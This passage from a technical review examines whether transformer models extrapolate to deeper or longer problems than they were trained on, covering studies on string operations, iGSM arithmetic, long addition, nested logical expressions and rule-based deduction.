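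Goedecke's published reply, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes different objections. It argues that the letter task is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a wrong one. The traces of real reasoning models contain many such changes of direction, often introduced by words like "wait". DataAlchemy's training data contains none, so the experiments can't show how much self-correction would help. But a fixed procedure is useful for studying depth because the experimenter can count the required operations exactly. A system that can't apply a known operation a third time has a limitation, whether or not the task counts as reasoning.

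Goedecke also doubted that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters would apply to models with billions. Results from the 3-billion-parameter models and the two fine-tuned ones largely resolve this doubt for the failures the paper reports. They do not resolve Goedecke's further point that the ability to reason may appear only in larger models, because the task does not require that kind of reasoning.

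His last objection is that people also reason badly outside their own field, so a claim that models do not "really" reason needs a comparison with humans or a definition of real reasoning. This is an argument against the word "mirage", but it does not change the measured accuracy. A human baseline also would not show whether the models failed because of their design or their data.

### The bound on test error

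The paper supports its experiments with a theorem. Let *B* be the largest possible loss on one problem, where loss is a measure of error, and let risk be the average loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of *n* training examples,

test risk ≤ training risk + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Here, training risk is the average loss on the training examples. The last term accounts for the chance that these examples don't represent the training distribution well. With 100,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, it is only about 0.4% of *B*. The middle term contributes most of the bound. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no problems in common.

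A model trained only at depth two never sees a problem of depth three, so Δ = 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2*B*. But the test risk can never exceed *B*, even if the model gets everything wrong, so the inequality gives no information. Because the loss is never negative, one can replace 2*B*Δ with *B*Δ, but the right-hand side is still at least *B*, and the theorem is still consistent with both total failure and perfect success.

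Δ shows that a test problem is new, but not whether a procedure learned from the training problems would solve it. In the paper's own results, a model trained on rotate–shift answered 100% of shift–rotate problems correctly and 0% of rotate–rotate problems, yet Δ was 1 for both because neither pair was in the training data. Δ does not distinguish a test at depth three from one at depth three hundred. Δ was also 1 for the arithmetic model that solved problems with more operations than any in its training set.

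An earlier version of the paper makes more specific predictions from stronger assumptions. According to one theorem, accuracy falls exponentially once a problem's novelty passes a threshold. But the proof assumes this exponential decline rather than deriving it, because it takes each new letter, operation or ordering to multiply the chance of success by a fixed factor below one. The threshold equals ln *P*₀ divided by a positive constant, where *P*₀ is the chance of success on familiar problems. Since *P*₀ is at most 1, the threshold is never above zero, so every problem with any novelty is already past it.

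In another formula, error rises with the square of the difference between the test length and the training length. This matches the pattern of failure at both shorter and longer lengths. But the formula assumes a model trained on one length, so it doesn't apply to models trained on several.

### Similar tasks with different training data

If narrow data caused these failures, models should do better on similar tasks with broader data. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on sequences with one number of functions and tested them on sequences with other numbers, as well as on new sequences of the same length. They padded each prompt to seven slots with an operation that does nothing. This keeps the prompt length constant as the number of functions changes, so it separates the effects of the two better than DataAlchemy does.

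Models with written steps did well when the test depth was close to the training depth, and worse as the gap grew. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to coverage: changing the number of real functions also changes how often each function appears in each slot and next to each other function. Models that encode absolute positions were more sensitive to changes in the slots than models that encode relative positions. Always having seven slots also makes the task easier, because a model may never have to work out when to stop, which the DataAlchemy models got wrong.

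Broader training sets for string problems are easy to build. Shin and colleagues first trained a model on 200,000 examples of single functions and 200,000 of two-function chains, covering 21 functions, all 441 ordered pairs and strings of four to eight letters. The training data therefore varied in both number of steps and string length before any test on longer chains. However, a separate program supplies the next function to apply, so the model does not have to track its position in the chain.

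In one study, models extrapolated even when trained at a single depth. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on string operations with written steps. Those trained on chains of three steps, or of three and five, did well on longer chains. Models without intermediate steps did not learn the underlying structure.

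Their theory measures distance step by step instead of comparing whole problems. If each written step has *k* tokens, they prove that

risk on the full chain ≤ (*Bk* / ln 2) × the sum of the risks on its separate steps.

The risks on the right are for steps that start from a correct intermediate state. This bound falls below *B* when the sum is less than ln 2 / *k*, or about 0.17 for steps of four letters. An entirely new chain can therefore have a useful guarantee if the training data cover each kind of step it needs. The sum grows with each added step, so the guarantee weakens on longer chains. Liang and colleagues add a penalty when the training data for a step differ from what the chain requires.

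A two-step solution has one intermediate string, and the answer always follows it. A three-step solution has two, so another intermediate string follows the first and the answer follows the second. Training only at depth two therefore gives the model no examples of writing one intermediate string after another, which every deeper problem requires. This may explain why models trained on three-step chains could continue to longer ones while the DataAlchemy models could not, though the two studies also differ in their operations and the format of their written steps.

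## Synthetic school arithmetic trained on a range of depths

While the DataAlchemy models learned from chains of exactly two operations, Ye and colleagues trained theirs on arithmetic problems with every number of operations from one up to a limit, then tested them on problems with up to one and a half times that limit. They generated all the training text with a program, iGSM, and trained the models from scratch, so we know which problem sizes the models had seen.

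### How iGSM builds a problem

iGSM starts by choosing a small world, such as two schools, the kinds of classroom in each school and the kinds of bag in each classroom. Each pairing, such as the school daypacks in each dance studio, is a quantity that the problem can define. The program then draws a dependency graph, which determines how to compute each of these quantities from up to four inputs, one of which may be a random number. It writes one English sentence per quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. Totals, such as all the backpacks in one school, get no sentence of their own, so the model has to derive them from the parts.

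The paper's seven-operation example asks how many backpacks Central High has. Two of its six sentences concern another school and don't matter. In a usable order, the other four give these facts:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers.
- The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.

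All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. So 17 + 13 gives 7 instead of 30. The solution has seven steps:

1. School daypacks per dance studio: 17
2. Messenger backpacks per film studio: 13
3. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7
4. Intermediate sum: 13 + 7 = 20
5. School daypacks per film studio: 12 + 20 = 9
6. Backpacks per film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
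7. Backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 16

iGSM counts every step as an operation, including those that only copy a given number. Steps 6 and 7 rely on facts that no sentence states: both kinds of bag are backpacks, and Central High has no dance studios, because anything the problem doesn't mention counts as zero. The training solutions always follow the order of dependence and leave out every quantity that the question doesn't need.

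The composition depth can be lower than the number of operations. It is six in this example and 13 in the paper's 21-operation example. Ye and colleagues controlled only the number of operations, so a test problem with 28 operations needs more written steps than any training problem, but its longest chain could be shorter than some chains in the training data. Longer problems tend to be deeper, so the experiment tests extrapolation to greater depth, but less directly than it tests extrapolation to more operations.

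### Training range, sampling and text length

The researchers built two training sets. The medium set has up to 15 operations per problem, and they tested the models trained on it on problems with 20 to 23. The hard set has up to 21 operations per problem, and they tested the models trained on it on problems with 28 to 32.

Neither set covers its range evenly. For each problem, iGSM draws two random numbers up to the limit and uses the smaller one as the number of operations. As a result, more than half of the problems in the hard set have seven operations or fewer, and only about one in 441 has the full 21. In contrast, the multiplication data for fine-tuning GPT-3 was weighted towards the largest problems. Ye and colleagues found that adding more easy problems helped the model learn, but they did not test whether the mix also affects extrapolation.

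The researchers trained the models on segments of 768 tokens for the medium set and 1,024 for the hard set. Each segment consisted of randomly generated problems and solutions joined end to end, and the researchers discarded the few that were too long to fit. In testing, they allowed up to 2,048 tokens. Because a problem could start almost anywhere in a segment, the models were trained on solutions at many positions, and their rotary encoding made absolute position matter less. Joining examples had also helped the DataAlchemy models handle new string lengths.

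Ye and colleagues also kept the total length of the test problems similar to that of the training problems, to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of longer text. This is possible because problems contain sentences irrelevant to the question, so a problem with few operations can still be long. iGSM problems normally get longer in proportion to the number of operations, as *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, so matching the lengths takes deliberate selection. The separation is incomplete, because a 32-operation solution still has more steps to write than any solution in training.

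### Accuracy beyond the training range

The researchers tested their main 12-layer model on 4,096 problems for each number of operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. They trained separate models for problems that end with the question and problems that begin with it.

| Training limit | Operations in test | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 99.1% | 99.3% |
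| 15 | 20 | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| 15 | 21 | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| 15 | 22 | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| 15 | 23 | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| 21 | 21 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 21 | 28 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 21 | 29 | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 21 | 30 | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| 21 | 31 | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 21 | 32 | 82.8% | 85.3% |

Memorised solutions can't explain these results. Removing the numbers and names from a solution leaves a template of the calculation, and the researchers split the templates so that none appeared in both training and testing. They estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates with 15 operations and 90 trillion with 21, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store.

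The models had clearly not learned to write a fixed number of steps. Their accuracy, unlike that of fine-tuned GPT-3 or the DataAlchemy models, does not collapse just past the training limit, but it falls much faster than it would if the error rate per operation stayed constant. An accuracy of 99.1% at 15 operations corresponds to an error rate of about 0.06% per operation, which would give 98.6% at 23 operations. The measured 76.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 1.1%. For the hard set, the implied rate rises from 0.03% at 21 operations to 0.6% at 32. In both cases the error rate per operation rose about twentyfold, so the models still applied the procedure past the training range, but less reliably.

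Accuracy was also still falling quickly at the end of the tested range, dropping by about seven percentage points between 22 and 23 operations. The results give no basis for expecting success at 50 or 100 operations.

Both training sets include every number of operations up to the limit. The paper has no comparison model trained only on, say, 15-operation problems, so it shows that a model trained with broad coverage can extrapolate, but not that the broad coverage was the cause. The experiment differs from DataAlchemy in the range of training depths, but also in the task, the amount of varied data and the way the examples fill the text. Switching to a Llama model of the same size made little difference to performance.

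### Planning before the first written step

Correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary calculations, even beyond the training range. In the seven-operation example, a model could make unnecessary calculations about the other school's classrooms, but the trained models almost never did. To choose a useful first step, a model must already have some information about which quantities the answer depends on.

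Ye and colleagues looked for this information inside the network with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal numbers. They froze the trained model, cut the text off at a chosen point and added the name of one quantity. They then trained a linear classifier on the last layer, along with a small adjustment to the input, to answer questions such as whether the solution needs that quantity. They used a randomly initialised network as a control, to check that the probe was not just learning the task itself.

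Before the model had written anything, the probe distinguished needed quantities from unneeded ones. When the question came last, its accuracy was 99.6% on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation problems. With the question first, accuracy at 32 operations was 99.3%. The models also represented which quantities depended on which others, including quantities irrelevant to the question.

This matters for extrapolation because a record of what the answer needs can guide a solution of any length. The record shows which steps remain and when to stop, which the DataAlchemy models got wrong. A model that had only learned typical solution lengths would not need such a record.

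The probes also suggest that on longer problems the models still encoded how the quantities were connected, but became less reliable at choosing which one to compute next. At each step, the model has to pick a quantity that is both needed and ready to compute. Most quantities don't qualify, so a probe that always answered "no" would score 92%, and accuracy on the true cases is more informative. When the question came last, that accuracy fell from 98.4% at 21 operations to 90.4% at 32, while accuracy in recognising true dependencies stayed at about 99%.

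The models' mistakes fit this account. In some wrong solutions, the model computed a quantity before its inputs were available. On problems with 28 to 32 operations, the probe correctly classified the quantity as not ready in only 57% to 64% of these cases, compared with about 99% accuracy overall, so the model's internal state was often wrong in the same way as the step it wrote. Ye and colleagues conclude that many errors are systematic and not just accidents of sampling. The evidence is correlational, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Changing the internal state and observing whether the next step changes would be a stronger test.

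### More layers help even with written steps

Written steps let a model use all its layers again for each calculation, so one might expect the number of layers to matter little here. Ye and colleagues tested this by training models with 4 to 20 layers on the hard set. These are the results for models about twice the size of the main one, with the question last and the best score taken from two training runs and two ways of generating the output:

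| Layers | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.9% |

Parameter count doesn't explain the difference. A narrower 20-layer model with about half as many parameters as the 4-layer model scored 87.4% at 32 operations. Most of the improvement came between four and eight layers, and the 4-layer model already did poorly at 21 operations, which is within its training range. The 8- and 20-layer models are more useful for judging extrapolation because they were nearly equal at 21 operations but eight percentage points apart at 32.

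The researchers attribute the benefit to planning. Each written calculation is short, but to choose the first one, the model may have to trace dependencies back from the question through many quantities before it writes anything. Probes on separate layers support this explanation. Probes on early layers identified needed quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, while probes on later layers were better at identifying those up to eight links away.

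If this is right, extrapolation is still limited when the model writes out its steps, because it has to plan the start of the solution in one pass and deeper problems can require more planning. A single layer may follow several links at once, so the limit is not one layer per link. Ye and colleagues also point out that a model that wrote out the backward search would not need to do it internally. The training solutions in iGSM never include that search, so extra layers may help partly because of the solution format.

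### Davis's objections

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, rejected most of the paper's conclusions, accepting only that the models write solutions without unnecessary steps. Some of the objections concern extrapolation itself, and others concern whether the results apply to real word problems.

Davis argued that the test problems differ from the training problems only in the number of sentences. The review compares this to training a classifier to tell cats from toasters, then finding that it can also tell dogs from blenders. The new images are technically out of distribution, but success on them is not impressive.

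However, keeping everything else the same helps isolate the effect of depth. If the test had also introduced new sentence forms, a failure could have come from either change. Models can still fail when only depth changes, as the DataAlchemy models did when given one more familiar operation. Davis also understated the extrapolation, describing it as 15 operations in training and 21 in testing. The tests went up to 23 operations for the training set limited to 15, and up to 32 for the one limited to 21.

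Davis also argued that high accuracy is unsurprising because arithmetic modulo 23 allows only 1,587 different additions, subtractions and multiplications. This helps explain why the models rarely make arithmetic errors within the training range. But problems at every depth draw on the same 1,587 calculations, so their small number doesn't explain how the models handle problems with more operations than those in training. Using modular arithmetic does limit the result to problems in which the numbers stay small. In ordinary arithmetic, repeated multiplication would produce longer and longer numbers, adding another source of error.

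The uniformity of the problems is more relevant to the depth claim. Davis noted that 7 billion templates is few for combinations of 15 elements, and calculated that it amounts to about 3.9 choices per operation. The correct figure is (7 × 10⁹)^(1/15), or about 4.5, since 3.9 choices would give only about 700 million templates. The correction doesn't change the argument, although 7 billion is a lower bound, so the true number of choices may be higher.

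The problems use so few kinds of step that the training data can cover nearly all of them, and deeper problems mostly require more steps of the same kinds. The experiment therefore shows extrapolation under favourable conditions, but does not test problems that are both deeper and made of less familiar steps.

Davis's remaining criticisms concern relevance to natural language. The sentences follow a few templates and are often nonsensical, such as those giving the number of "each Ice Cream's Pineapple". Arithmetic modulo 23 makes no sense in a story, since seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies in total. Real school problems also require common sense, such as knowing that selling milk leaves a farmer with less milk and more money. Davis also argued that a transformer trained only on such text is not a language model.

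These are good reasons not to treat the accuracies as estimates of how well language models solve school mathematics, but they don't affect the finding that a transformer learned a procedure and applied it to problems with more operations than it had seen in training. Davis anticipated this reply, and wrote that the critique would have been unnecessary if the paper had been presented as a study of arithmetic constraints modulo 23. Ye and colleagues had deliberately left out common-sense reasoning and cautioned against applying their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

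Davis could not find the size of the training set. There was no fixed set, because the program generated new problems throughout training. The batch sizes and step counts in the paper's appendix imply about 39 billion training tokens for the medium set and 52 billion for the hard set. The models were therefore trained very heavily on one narrow family of problems.

### Later uses of iGSM

Later studies have used iGSM for related questions without repeating the original experiment. Ye and colleagues tested whether including mistakes and their corrections in the training data improves accuracy. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* used iGSM to study how the difficulty of fine-tuning examples affects performance on harder problems, rather than what a model can learn from scratch.

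*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), a study of rotary encoding and length generalization, is the closest in design to the original study and also trained 12-layer models on iGSM problems. It used about 1.2 billion training tokens, roughly a fortieth of the hard-set total, in segments of 2,048 tokens. Because it used so much less training and longer segments, a different level of extrapolation would neither confirm nor refute the original result. A later study of reinforcement learning pretrained its models on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, which leaves much more room to test greater depths.

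## Long addition and nested expressions

Long addition and nested expressions separate length from depth better than the iGSM problems do. Extra digits make a sum much longer but usually add little to its composition depth, and an expression can be nested more deeply without more operators.

### Why reversed digits help

Take 4758 + 1246 = 6004. On paper, people work from the right:

1. 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
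2. 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so write 6.

A model that writes the answer in the usual order has to produce the 6 before writing any of the work that leads to it. If the first number were 4753, the answer would be 5999, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. The model therefore has to resolve the whole chain of carries in one forward pass.

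With all the numbers reversed, the same sum is 8574 + 6421 = 4006, and the model can write each digit as it computes it. Each step needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. The model can work out this unwritten carry from the previous column's two digits and answer digit. In the third column, for example, 7 and 2 make 9 but the answer digit is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out to the fourth column. The answer digits therefore double as the intermediate steps, and each step is one of only 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry).

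Sums of long random numbers rarely contain long chains of carries. A carry into one column affects the next only if the first column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. An answer digit therefore depends on digits more than three columns back only about one time in a thousand, which makes adding random 100-digit numbers mainly a test of input length.

### Position encodings and number formats

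Early results were poor. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, with problem lengths of 1 to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. They compared four position encodings with no encoding, using three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding. Nearly all the models mastered the training lengths, but their performance on longer problems varied widely.

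The models with no position encoding ranked best overall. Such a transformer can still work out the order of tokens, because each token receives information only from earlier ones. The encoding from Google's T5 model ranked close behind. It learns a value for each distance between tokens and treats all distances above a threshold alike. Rotary encoding and absolute encoding, which gives each position its own vector, did poorly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) attributes the poor absolute results partly to the absence of the higher positions from training.

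Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained models to write intermediate steps on problems up to length 8. Among the mathematical and reasoning tasks, this helped only with addition, and the gain in length was small. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that the 2023 models reached 1.125 times their training length.

Zhou and colleagues got much further with a 25-million-parameter model trained on sums of 1 to 40 digits. Their best run scored over 98% on sums of 100 digits, the longest they tested. They combined four techniques:

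- *Reversed digits*, as in the example above.
- *Index hints*, which label each column with a symbol. The example becomes a8b5c7d4 + a6b4c2d1 = a4b0c0d6. To compute the digit after "c" in the answer, the model can look for the digits after "c" in the two numbers.
- *FIRE*, a position encoding that learns a function of the distance between two tokens relative to the current position. This relative distance always lies between 0 and 1, so longer inputs don't produce values outside that range.
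- *Randomised positions*, which number the tokens in order but with random gaps, so that training includes position numbers larger than any the tests require.

The index hints mainly helped models find the right digits. Without them, no encoding extrapolated well, and the FIRE models did poorly even on 40-digit sums. Models trained on up to 10 digits often failed at 11 because they summed digits next to the correct ones. Errors were about equally common with and without carries, which also suggests that carrying wasn't the main difficulty.

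This success comes partly from training that covered every hint symbol and position number in the longer sums. Each example used a random run of consecutive hints from an ordered list of 102 symbols, so a model that never saw a sum longer than 40 digits still learned all the symbols it would need for 100. Randomised positions gave the same coverage of position numbers, so the longer sums were new only in their length.

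Covering the labels and positions was not enough by itself, though, as the results for FIRE at different training lengths show:

| Longest sum in training | Longest sum solved well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | at least 2.5 |

The models with shorter training ranges had more examples, with 120 million for sums of up to 10 digits compared with 30 million for sums of up to 40. The range of training lengths mattered more than the number of different sums. The results are from the best of several runs, so they show what the method can achieve rather than what a single run would typically produce.

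Results varied widely between runs. Ten FIRE models trained on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights, all did perfectly on the training lengths, but their accuracy at 100 digits ranged from near zero to over 98%. Changing only the order of the training data also made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. A model with 268 million parameters was no more consistent, and stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, helped only a little.

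Accuracy within the training range could not show which models would extrapolate. An experiment with only one run per condition could report success or failure by luck. In runs that did extrapolate, over 90% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit, so exact match may also exaggerate the differences between those runs.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that nothing in the transformer's design prevents length generalization. Their results support this for addition written in a very helpful format. The results do not establish a general ranking of position encodings, because the effect of each technique depends on the others used with it. For example, randomised positions greatly improved FIRE but made another relative encoding worse, and inserting random spaces between digits helped rotary encoding but harmed models with no position encoding.

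### Borrowing length from a related task

Longer training examples can help even when they come from a related task rather than the one being tested. *Extrapolation by Association* trained six-layer models on reversed addition with numbers of 1 to 16 digits. Accuracy fell soon after 16 digits when the models were trained on this task alone, but when they were also trained on related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

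In one version, the two related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking which columns receive a carry. For the reversed sum 8574 + 6421, the answers are 4995 and 0111. Adding these answers column by column, again without carrying, gives the correct sum, 4006.

The related tasks therefore taught the models nearly all the computation needed for 32-digit addition, so the models only needed the shorter sums to learn how to combine the two results. Training with just one of the related tasks worked less well, and column sums helped more than carry marks. Subtraction also worked as a related task. Like addition, it requires the model to align columns and pass information from one to the next.

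Seeing longer inputs was not enough to help models add longer numbers. A control task had the same format as addition, but the model only had to copy the first number. Training on long examples of this task did not help with long sums. Similarly, long examples of reversing a string did not help models copy longer strings. But long examples of reversing and of switching between capital and small letters did help models that had to do both to the same string.

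The improvement extended only to 32 digits, the longest length in the related tasks' training data. Accuracy stayed low beyond that, so the models had not learned a procedure for numbers of any length. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy varied considerably across five starting seeds, even with identical data, and fluctuated during training. Transfer worked best when the tasks' training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two. The researchers suggest that with a larger difference, the model learns to associate each task with its own length.

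Measurements inside the models suggest that they reused parts of their computation across related tasks. The researchers disabled one attention head at a time (each layer has several, which perform separate attention steps) and measured how much performance on each task dropped. Related tasks generally depended on more similar heads at the points in training when transfer between them was stronger. This is a correlation, but together with the failed control it supports the idea that models transfer a method and not just familiarity with longer text.

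These results make training coverage harder to define. A 30-digit sum is longer than the addition examples the model trained on, but within the range of lengths it saw in related tasks. Based on the addition examples alone, the result would look like extrapolation to nearly twice the training length. Given the related tasks, it looks more like a new combination of familiar operations at a familiar length.

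The same ambiguity affects models pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, that its developers had published from different stages of its training. The model could not do reversed addition before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, later copies generalized to longer sums than earlier ones did. Training on general text and code therefore helped the model handle length, though the experiment doesn't identify which texts were responsible.

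Rotary encoding also gave better transfer than no position encoding, though Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite for single tasks. So the best encoding depends on what else is in the training data, as well as on the number format.

### Nesting and length in logical expressions

He used true-or-false expressions whose depth and length can vary separately, writing 1 for true, 0 for false, and each operator after its inputs. For example, "(1 or 0) and (not 0)" becomes "1 0 or 0 not and", which has three operators but a depth of two.

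The models in He's comparison were trained on expressions with up to five operators. For expressions with the same number of operators, accuracy fell quickly towards 50%, the level of guessing, as nesting increased. At the same depth, accuracy dropped once expressions were longer than those in training, then fluctuated without a clear trend. Length therefore correlated only weakly with accuracy, even though exceeding the training length reduced it.

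He's models had to answer in one pass, so they could not write down the values of inner expressions. His proposed remedy evaluates the expression in rounds. In each round, a transformer called the *locator*, trained to recognise expressions that are ready to evaluate, marks where each one ends. Ordinary software cuts the text at those marks, and a second transformer, the *replacer*, rewrites each piece with the computed value. In the example, the first round replaces "1 0 or" with 1 and "0 not" with 1, leaving "1 1 and", which the second round replaces with 1.

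He trained these models on expressions of depth five or less. At depth 12, the combined system scored 66.7%, while a model that answered directly scored 51.8%. If failed evaluations give the right answer half the time by chance, the system actually solved only about a third of the problems. Looping without the separate locator and replacer did not help, and accuracy fell to almost zero by depth eight.

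Two related studies also found that trained models struggle beyond their training depth. Richard (2024), in *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, studied the simpler task of closing a series of open brackets. Richard derived by hand a set of weights that works at any depth, but transformers that learned the task by ordinary training did not extrapolate to greater depths. They needed many examples and large internal vectors to reach high accuracy even on tests nearly as deep as the training set.

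*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests general language models and models trained from scratch on logical expressions nested to different depths. The models trained from scratch saw only a limited range of depths in training. The general models struggled with deep nesting, even after fine-tuning and with long written reasoning, because small errors spread through the chain. Large models trained from scratch on many examples extrapolated slightly. The paper's remedy, which resembles He's, is a program that works through the expression's structure and calls the model on one part at a time. With it, both kinds of model handled greater depths, but not perfectly.

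In both remedies, software handles the repetition, so the models only have to carry out small steps familiar from training. The remaining errors show that even these steps are difficult to get right every time.

### An exact solution with 280 parameters

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed to evaluate true-or-false expressions with brackets around every operation. It has only 280 learnable parameters and can compute each small step exactly. It repeats a single layer, and each repetition evaluates all the most deeply nested expressions at once.

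For "((1 or 0) and (not 0))", the layer works as follows:

1. It adds 1 to a running count at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing bracket. The count reaches its maximum, 2, inside "(1 or 0)" and "(not 0)".
2. It separates these two expressions, so that tokens in one cannot affect the other.
3. In each, attention gathers the operator and its inputs in one place, and a small network looks up the result.
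4. It replaces both expressions with their values and leaves everything else unchanged. The result is equivalent to "(1 and 1)".

The next repetition gives 1, and the model stops because no brackets remain. Ito and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this procedure gives the right answer for any correctly bracketed expression, however long or deeply nested.

They then tested whether a model starting from random weights could learn suitable ones by training only on expressions of depth one and two. For true-or-false expressions, nine of ten runs succeeded. Larger versions also learned arithmetic that keeps only the last digit (924 parameters, ten of ten runs) and ListOps, a set of nested operations such as taking the maximum of several digits (4,416 parameters, nine of ten runs). Every successful model scored 100% at each depth from 3 to 30, on 100 problems per depth. The longest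 problem had 41,389 tokens.

The model learns part of the algorithm, but its designers built in most of it. Training determines which symbols raise or lower the count, which tokens attention combines, and what each operation returns. The architecture contains the running count, the selection of the deepest expressions, the separation between them, the replacement step and the rule for stopping. He's locator, by contrast, had to learn from examples how to find the end of each expression that is ready to evaluate. This model's training targets also help by specifying where the final value should appear and requiring every other position to be blank.

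The training data also contain all eight possible single operations on true-or-false values, ignoring the order of the inputs. A deeper expression requires only more repetitions of these operations, and the architecture determines how many.

Ito and colleagues compared their design with ordinary looped transformers. They trained these on the same bracketed expressions and specified how many repetitions to use in testing. On true-or-false expressions, several runs learned the training depths almost perfectly but scored only 50% to 61% at depth three, close to guessing. So brackets and repetition together were not enough to produce the exact result. The comparison is weaker for arithmetic and ListOps, because only one of five runs with each position encoding learned the training depths in the time allowed.

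The design is exact only under restrictions that most problems don't meet. Brackets have to show the complete structure, and each operation can have at most three inputs. Ordinary language rarely marks its structure so clearly, and a model that has to infer the structure can get it wrong before evaluating anything. Long addition doesn't fit either, because the model evaluates neighbouring expressions separately, but each column of a sum may need a carry from the one before. The problem would have to represent those carries explicitly.

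## Logical deduction from English rules and in Lean

Deduction problems give a list of facts and rules in no particular order, and the model has to find the ones that lead to the answer, whereas in nested expressions the brackets or the order of the operators show which operation comes next. An early experiment on deduction problems found that models extrapolated successfully to greater depths. A much larger one from 2026 found that written steps can make extrapolation worse.

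### Facts and rules in English

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early pretrained transformer, on small sets of facts and rules in simple English. One set includes the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The model has to judge whether Bob is green, which takes two steps. Any statement that doesn't follow from the text counts as false. RoBERTa classifies the statement in one forward pass, so its reasoning is implicit.

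The researchers built five training sets, whose questions needed at most zero, one, two, three or five steps, and trained a separate model on each. They then tested every model on questions of up to five steps:

| Steps needed | Trained to 0 | Trained to 1 | Trained to 2 | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
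| 2 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The model trained on up to three steps was almost perfect on five-step questions. The model trained on up to two steps also saw a range of depths, but it failed on four-step questions, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. Clark and colleagues explain why the depth-zero model also scored below chance. It had learned to answer "false" to anything not given as a fact, but most of the deeper questions concerned statements that do follow from the text. The models trained to depths one and two probably also answered "false" when they couldn't reach a conclusion.

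The training sets differed in their texts as well as in question depth. For the three-step set, the program kept only texts in which at least one conclusion takes three steps. These texts therefore had more connected rules, and some may have contained chains of four or five steps, though no training question was about the conclusions of those chains.

The success also depended on familiar wording. When crowdworkers rephrased the facts and rules, the model trained on deductions of up to five steps scored 85.8% on questions that needed no deduction, 48.6% on those that needed two steps and 25.4% on those that needed four. Adding rephrased examples to the three-step model's training data brought its accuracy at four steps to 90.1%.

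### Statistical shortcuts

A model can reach high accuracy on such problems without deduction, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed with BERT, another early transformer, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, give facts and rules about a person called Alice and ask whether one further statement follows, which takes at most six steps to work out.

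They first proved that, with the right weights, a BERT model with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to *n* − 2 steps. In their construction, one layer reads the text and each later layer applies all the usable rules once. They built the 12-layer version by hand, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT on problems generated in two ways. Rules-first sampling draws facts and rules at random, then computes whether the query follows. Labels-first sampling randomly assigns true or false to each statement, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 80,000 problems at every depth from zero to six.

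| Training data | Test data | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
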